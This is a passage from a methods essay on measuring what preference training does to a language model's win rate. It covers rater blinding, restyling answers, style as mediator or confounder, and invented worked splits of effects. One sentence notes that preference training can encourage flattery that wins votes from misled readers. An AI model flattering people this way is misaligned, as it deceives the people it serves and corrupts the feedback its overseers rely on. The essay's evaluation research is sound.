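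Those two trials also show that imitation can fail, since raters identified most patients anyway. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* describes a pain trial in which each participant took morphine, the nerve-pain drug gabapentin, a combination of the two, and lorazepam in turn, for five weeks each. Lorazepam was the active placebo because it causes sleepiness and dizziness, as morphine does. About two thirds of participants still guessed correctly.

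It is also unclear how much active placebos change results. *Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomised trials* (Laursen, Nejstgaard et al., 2023) reviewed trials that used both an active and an ordinary placebo. The estimate was compatible with anything from an important difference to an irrelevant one, although two additional analyses found a larger and significant difference. Laursen and colleagues advise researchers to consider the choice of placebo carefully when a drug has obvious side effects and patients report the outcome.

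An active placebo can also have a treatment effect. According to *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives*, researchers testing psychiatric drugs used atropine as the placebo because it dries the mouth. Patients on atropine did so much better than expected that the researchers suspected it had a psychiatric effect of its own.

For a language model, the equivalent would be a copy of the SFT model that has learned the preference-trained model's style without the preference training. A developer could make one by fine-tuning the SFT model on the preference-trained model's answers. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that this is feasible, since two different base models became hard to tell apart after learning from the same ChatGPT dialogues.

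That control would have the same problem as atropine. The preference-trained model's answers may be better informed or better organized as well as differently phrased, and the control would learn some of these improvements too. Comparing the two would then understate the benefit of preference training.

A safer method starts from the SFT model's answers. A third model would restyle them to match the preference-trained model's length, layout and phrasing, and the developer would fine-tune the SFT model on the restyled versions. The content would then come from the SFT model and only the style from the preference-trained model. A simpler version would prompt the SFT model to write at a given length with a given layout, but Sun and colleagues' results for length and format prompts suggest that this would hide much less. None of the studies described here built such a control for preference training.

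Raters would compare the preference-trained model with both the plain SFT model and the restyled one. If it beat the plain model 60% of the time and the restyled one 52% of the time, most of its advantage would come from features that restyling can copy. The 8-point difference would still combine the effects of liking the style and recognizing it, because a rater may also mistake the restyled answer for the trained model's.

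### A protocol

Rewriting is easier to add to an existing evaluation than a new control model is. The following protocol compares an SFT model with its preference-trained successor.

1. Collect both models' answers to the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, and store them.
2. Choose a rewriter that is unrelated to the models and to any model whose answers they learned from. Give it one fixed instruction that specifies the length and layout and tells it to keep every fact, hedge, refusal and piece of advice. It should rewrite each answer separately, without seeing the other one, and it should also rewrite answers that already look plain.
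3. Check the meaning. A program compares numbers, names and quotations, and people who don't know the source compare a random sample of rewrites with the originals. Report the error rate for each model separately, because a rewriter that damages one model's answers more often creates a new bias.
4. Train a classifier on some of the rewritten answers and test it on the rest, with no prompt in both sets. Its accuracy shows how much an expert could still learn.
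5. Randomly assign half the raters to the original answers and half to the rewritten ones. No rater should see both versions of an answer.
6. After the ratings are finished, ask both groups which answer in each pair came from the preference-trained model, and calculate a blinding index for each group.

The classifier and the guess question can give different results, as they did for the game-theory problems. The raters' guesses matter more for the bias in this comparison. But if the classifier still succeeds, blinding may fail with other raters, or with the same raters after a few more weeks of practice.

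The number of guesses also matters. With 400 independent guesses, the 95% interval around an index of zero runs from about −0.1 to 0.1. With 50, it runs from about −0.28 to 0.28, so a team could report that rewriting had restored blinding when raters still guessed correctly 60% of the time.

The developer needs a group that reads the originals to measure what rewriting changed. Suppose the preference-trained model wins 62% of votes on the originals, with a blinding index of 0.50, and 56% on the rewrites, with an index of 0.10. If half the raters expect the trained model to be better and this shifts their votes by 20 points, as in the earlier calculation, the bias is 5 points on the originals and 1 point on the rewrites. Recognition then explains 4 of the 6 points that the model lost. The other 2 could come from a style that raters liked for its own sake, from content that the rewriter damaged,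 or from chance. An experiment with 80% power to detect a 6-point drop needs about 1,050 votes in each group and estimates the drop with a standard error of about 2 points.

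## Whether recognizable style is a confound or part of the effect

When rewriting a preference-trained model's outputs lowers its win rate, the developer has to decide whether the lost votes reflected quality. Raters may have cast them because the layout helped them read or because they recognized the model. Researchers often call style a "confound" without separating these cases.

### How training reaches the vote

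Training can change a rater's vote by improving the content, by making the style easier to read, or by revealing the answer's source through its style. In the example about cooked beans, the trained model might win because it gives better information, such as the advice to check the smell. It might also win because people can find the same information faster in a bulleted list than in a rambling paragraph. Or the list might reveal that the answer came from the finished assistant, which the rater expects to be more reliable.

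These paths are not fully separate. Content can also reveal which model wrote an answer, as the story about somebody's mother would, and an answer that covers more points is usually longer. Removing the bullets would not stop a rater from recognizing a model by the content of its answers.

A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors give a new drug mainly to younger patients, who recover faster anyway. Age then makes the drug look better than it is, and adjusting for age corrects the error. A mediator is a step between the treatment and the outcome. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide the drug's benefit.

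Preference training produces the recognizable style, so style mediates the effect of training and does not confound it. Prompts would be a confounder if the models answered different ones, so evaluators give both models the same prompts.

Researchers don't always distinguish confounders from mediators. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) call length a confounder in some places and an "undesirable mediator" in others. They were correcting AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Adjusting for a mediator is legitimate, but the result then describes what the training did apart from that mediator, rather than its total effect.

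Style becomes a confounder if the question is about content rather than training. Suppose a researcher compares accurate answers with inaccurate ones to learn whether raters prefer accuracy. If training also gave the accurate answers a better layout, the layout could explain the votes.

Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, analyse this problem for political texts. Researchers can randomly assign campaign advertisements to readers, but they can't assign negativity alone, because each advertisement has other features too. In one of their invented examples, negativity lowers turnout by 8 percentage points. A simple comparison gives 10.7 points, even with random assignment, because negative advertisements also differ from the others in how often they discuss policy.

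Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that the treatment itself produces. For example, negative advertisements usually have a negative tone because they are negative, so the tone is part of the treatment. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to measure the whole effect of preference training should not adjust for the layout that the training produced.

Recognition is also a mediator, and the objection to it is that it distorts measurement. Developers use votes to learn how good an answer is for the reader. A rater's guess about the source changes the vote without changing the answer, much as an assessor's belief can raise a patient's score when the patient feels no better.

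### Three effects to choose from

A developer can measure three different effects, depending on which paths the experiment leaves open.

| Effect | Paths included | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Content, style, recognition | How satisfied people are with the answers as written, including what they believe about the source |
| Effect with recognition blocked | Content, style | What raters would say if they had no idea of the source |
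| Effect with style held equal | Content | Whether the trained model's answers are better in what they tell the reader |

The total effect is only a rough guide to user satisfaction. Users of a released product know its name, and the experiment with flattering and unflattering descriptions of GPT and Claude suggests that reputation still affects people's opinions after they use a model. But users rarely see the older version's answer beside the new one, so recognition may affect them differently than it affects raters.

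Researchers usually estimate the effect with style held equal by using a statistical control, like the one on public leaderboards. Dubois and colleagues estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a formula with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. When they told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the control and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. With the control, open models trained with RLHF lost the most places in the ranking.

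A control of this kind needs overlap, meaning that both models sometimes write answers of similar length. Without it, the formula extrapolates to a comparison that never took place. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* cut nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled estimate was 25.9%, because the formula attributed the losses to length. Restraining the length term lowered the estimate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

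*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for overlap, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where overlap is missing. A comparison of a model before and after preference training might well fail such a check if training roughly doubles the length of every answer, as it did in the cactus example.

It is also unclear what length to hold responses to. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% when the researchers changed only the length they asked for. They argue that many questions have no well-defined right length for an answer.

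### The case for removing style

People who want to remove style usually assume that the developer wants to know whether the model has become more capable. Some developers do, but Lambert's textbook describes preference training as largely a matter of style. A developer who trained a model to explain things clearly, then removed the clarity before measuring, would find little improvement even if the training had worked well.

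Another premise is that raters reward style far more than its usefulness justifies. Feuer and colleagues asked LLM judges for an overall preference and for separate scores on five criteria. Across models, the style score correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. The 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks because completeness reached 0.963, so stronger models probably did better on most criteria at once, and because each judge gave the overall preference and the separate scores together. The team's experiment with altered answers is more convincing, since a sarcastic tone lowered a model's rating far more than a changed fact did.

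Those judges were language models, and human voters seem to be more selective about formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues used simple keyword rules to sort the French arena's votes by task. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning on requests for advice and 34.7% higher odds on summaries. On translations, where bold has little use, the odds were 11.8% lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Extra code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds on coding requests but 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. If voters treated formatting only as a sign of a strong model, they would probably reward it on every task. This evidence is tentative because nobody has validated the keyword rules.

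Controlling for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Such agreement is sometimes offered as proof that removing style improves a measurement, but this version of the arena's ranking came from human votes that were not adjusted for length, so it included people's own preference for long answers. The result therefore supports correcting an automatic judge that favors length more than people do, but it does not show whether human ratings should be corrected too.

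Li and colleagues come closer to answering the question because they also adjusted the human votes for style. An LLM judge's ranking correlated at 0.949 with the adjusted human ranking, and at 0.986 once they adjusted the judge in the same way. People and the judge therefore agree well after the adjustment. They could still be agreeing on something other than quality, and the French rankings did not match capability benchmarks any better after adjustment.

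The remaining premise is that style is easy to copy. If one sentence in a prompt can raise a win rate from 50% to 64%, expensive training shouldn't get credit for the same gain. This is a good argument for a stronger baseline, but not for removing style. The developer can compare the preference-trained model with an SFT model whose prompt asks for the same length and layout. The trained model then gets no advantage from any style that a prompt can produce, and raters still judge answers as people would read them.

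### The case for keeping style

The total effect of training includes everything the training causes, so it includes a recognizable style. But it also includes the votes that come from recognition, since training causes those too. Anyone who wants to keep style but exclude those votes also has to argue that style does readers some good.

Research on teaching provides evidence for that premise. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants on devices that mark what matters in a text, such as headings and emphasis. On average, these devices helped people remember and apply the material, and reduced the mental effort they reported. The participants were learning from instructional material, not choosing between chatbots, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. Still, a heading that helps a student would probably be of some use to someone reading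 about food storage.

Readers can also like things that don't help them, which is why preference training can encourage flattery. A flattering answer may win votes from people it has misled. A measurement that includes style will combine harmless and harmful styles unless the developer studies them separately.

Defenders can also argue that votes on the original text predict what people will choose, because the released model will answer in the same style. But a vote after a minute's reading is a poor guide to months of use. Participants in the experiments on "delve" and "nuanced" appeared to avoid words they had learned to associate with AI, and readers may tire of a layout they liked at first.

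The two cases support different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. A developer who claims that people prefer the trained model's answers should not adjust for style. One who claims that training made the model more knowledgeable should adjust for it or, better, test the model on questions with checkable answers. Neither case justifies counting votes that come from recognizing the model. The effect with recognition blocked is therefore usually the best main result for preference training. It is useful to report the effect with style held equal as well, much as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings together.

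### Dividing 20 points

A hypothetical experiment shows how a developer could measure all three effects. Raters, randomly divided into three groups, compare a preference-trained model with its SFT predecessor on the same prompts. The first group reads the original answers without names. The second reads the same answers but believes the researchers' false claim that one model wrote both. The last group also believes this claim, but reads answers that a third model has rewritten in a common style.

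| What the raters read | Trained model's win rate | Points above 50% | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, names hidden | 70% | 20 | |
| Original answers, supposedly from one model | 66% | 16 | 4 |
| Rewritten answers, supposedly from one model | 60% | 10 | 6 |

The total effect is 20 points. It falls to 16 when raters believe all the outputs come from a single source, so 4 points came from recognition. It falls to 10 when the outputs are rewritten to hold style equal, so another 6 came from style that raters valued for itself, and the remaining 10 came from content. A developer who reported only the 10-point effect would exclude the 4 points due to recognition, but also the 6 that reflect a real preference for the style.

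With 1,000 independent votes in each group, the 95% interval around a drop from 70% to 66% runs from about 0 to 8 points. Detecting that drop four times out of five takes about 2,100 votes per group.

### How the division can fail

The subtraction assumes that the effects add up, and whether they do depends partly on the scale. On the log-odds scale that leaderboards use, recognition accounts for 22% of the trained model's advantage, close to the 20% in percentage points. The results differ more when one model wins nearly every comparison. If the win rates were 95%, 90% and 80%, recognition would account for 11% of the advantage in percentage points but 25% in log-odds.

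The effects can also depend on one another. Suppose the researchers add two groups who see correct labels, and the trained model wins 72% of comparisons with the original answers and 69% with the rewritten ones. Knowing the source then adds 6 points when the answers keep their style (72 against 66) and 9 when they don't (69 against 60), perhaps because reputation matters more when raters have less else to go on. Style adds 6 points among raters who believe both answers come from one source and 3 among those who know the truth. Neither effect then has a single size, so the developer should report all of these win rates.

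Raters must also believe that one model wrote both answers. Suppose only half of them do, and the rest vote as the unlabelled group did, choosing the trained model 70% of the time. If the overall rate is 66%, the believers chose it 62% of the time. Recognition is then worth 8 points rather than the apparent 4, and style only 2, if rewriting hid the source from everybody. Asking raters afterwards whether they believed the description would reveal the problem.

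Raters who believe the description may still favour a familiar style without forming any opinion about its source. LLM judges may do the same. The eight that Ansari and colleagues tested favoured their own answers slightly more with names hidden than with names shown, and the team suggests that they were responding to style, formatting or habits of reasoning. People who have used one chatbot for years might also find its style natural. The experiment would count their preference as a liking for the style itself, although a newcomer would not share it.

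Finally, the rewriter must preserve the content. If it drops useful advice from the trained model's longer answers and so lowers that model's win rate by 3 points, the win rate with intact content would have been 63%, and content would account for 13 points and style for only 3. A rewriter can also help the SFT model by clarifying a confused explanation, which would again make the content effect look too small.

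### Where style ends and content begins

Even a perfect rewriter needs an instruction about what to keep, and that instruction determines what counts as content. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes the same choice in any study of how texts affect readers. Researchers first need a rule, called a codebook function, that reduces each text to a few features. For candidates' biographies, the rule might record whether a text mentions military service. Egami and colleagues argue that no single rule is correct, because the right one depends on the question.

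Any such rule also leaves out some of what the text says. To attribute an effect to the recorded feature, researchers have to assume that the feature is unrelated to anything else in the text that affects readers. For example, the rule would treat two biographies that mention military service as the same, even if one added that the army dishonourably discharged the candidate, which would matter to voters.

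Hedging raises the same difficulty for preference training. The trained model wrote that beans "generally" keep for three to four days, and a rewriter could delete that word as a mannerism or keep it as a warning that there are exceptions. The advice to throw the beans out if in doubt could be read as a stock closing remark or as the most important sentence in the answer. Reclassifying it moves points between style and content, even though the raters' votes stay the same.

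Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, hold fixed the features of a text that its writer isn't free to change. Their example is an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. She can't turn a course on Bayesian statistics into one on organic chemistry, but she can describe it more directly. They therefore hold the topic, prerequisites and learning goals fixed and search the remaining features for the one that most affects enrolment. A developer could likewise count every claim, warning and piece of advice as content, and count as style whatever can change while those stay fixed. This definition is practical, but it is still the developer's choice.

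Language models may help with the statistical side. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) have a model produce the texts and use its internal representation of them to adjust for features other than the one under study. According to Wibisono and Wang, researchers using this method still have to specify which feature they want to study.

Fong and Grimmer conclude that some standard measures of direct effects can't be defined for texts. In medicine, a mediator such as blood pressure can differ between two patients who take the same drug. But a text's words fix its features, so nobody can change its tone while holding the text constant. A rewritten answer is a different text, and its win rate depends on which of the many possible rewrites the researchers used.

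Recognition doesn't have this problem, because researchers can change what raters believe about a text's author without editing the text. In the invented experiment, the estimate of 4 points for recognition is therefore more reliable than the division of the other 16 between style and content, provided that raters believed what they were told.

Using many versions of each text makes it easier to examine whether some other feature of the texts accounts for part of an effect. Fong and Grimmer tested whether mentioning an American commitment to Hong Kong increased support for the protesters there, and wrote the commitment in 100 different ways. Mentioning it raised support by 5.23 points on a 100-point scale in the original experiment and by 2.68 in a repeat. They noticed that texts that included the commitment also mentioned dates more often. Because the wording varied, they could adjust for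 dates without new data, which lowered the estimates to 4.74 and 2.54. Most researchers could not have done this, since 97% of the 29 survey experiments in their review of political science journals used a single text for each condition.

A developer could use several rewriters, telling some to keep every hedge and others to delete them. If the trained model won 57%, 60% and 64% of votes under three such instructions, content would account for 7 to 14 points and style for 9 to 2, depending on what each rewriter kept.
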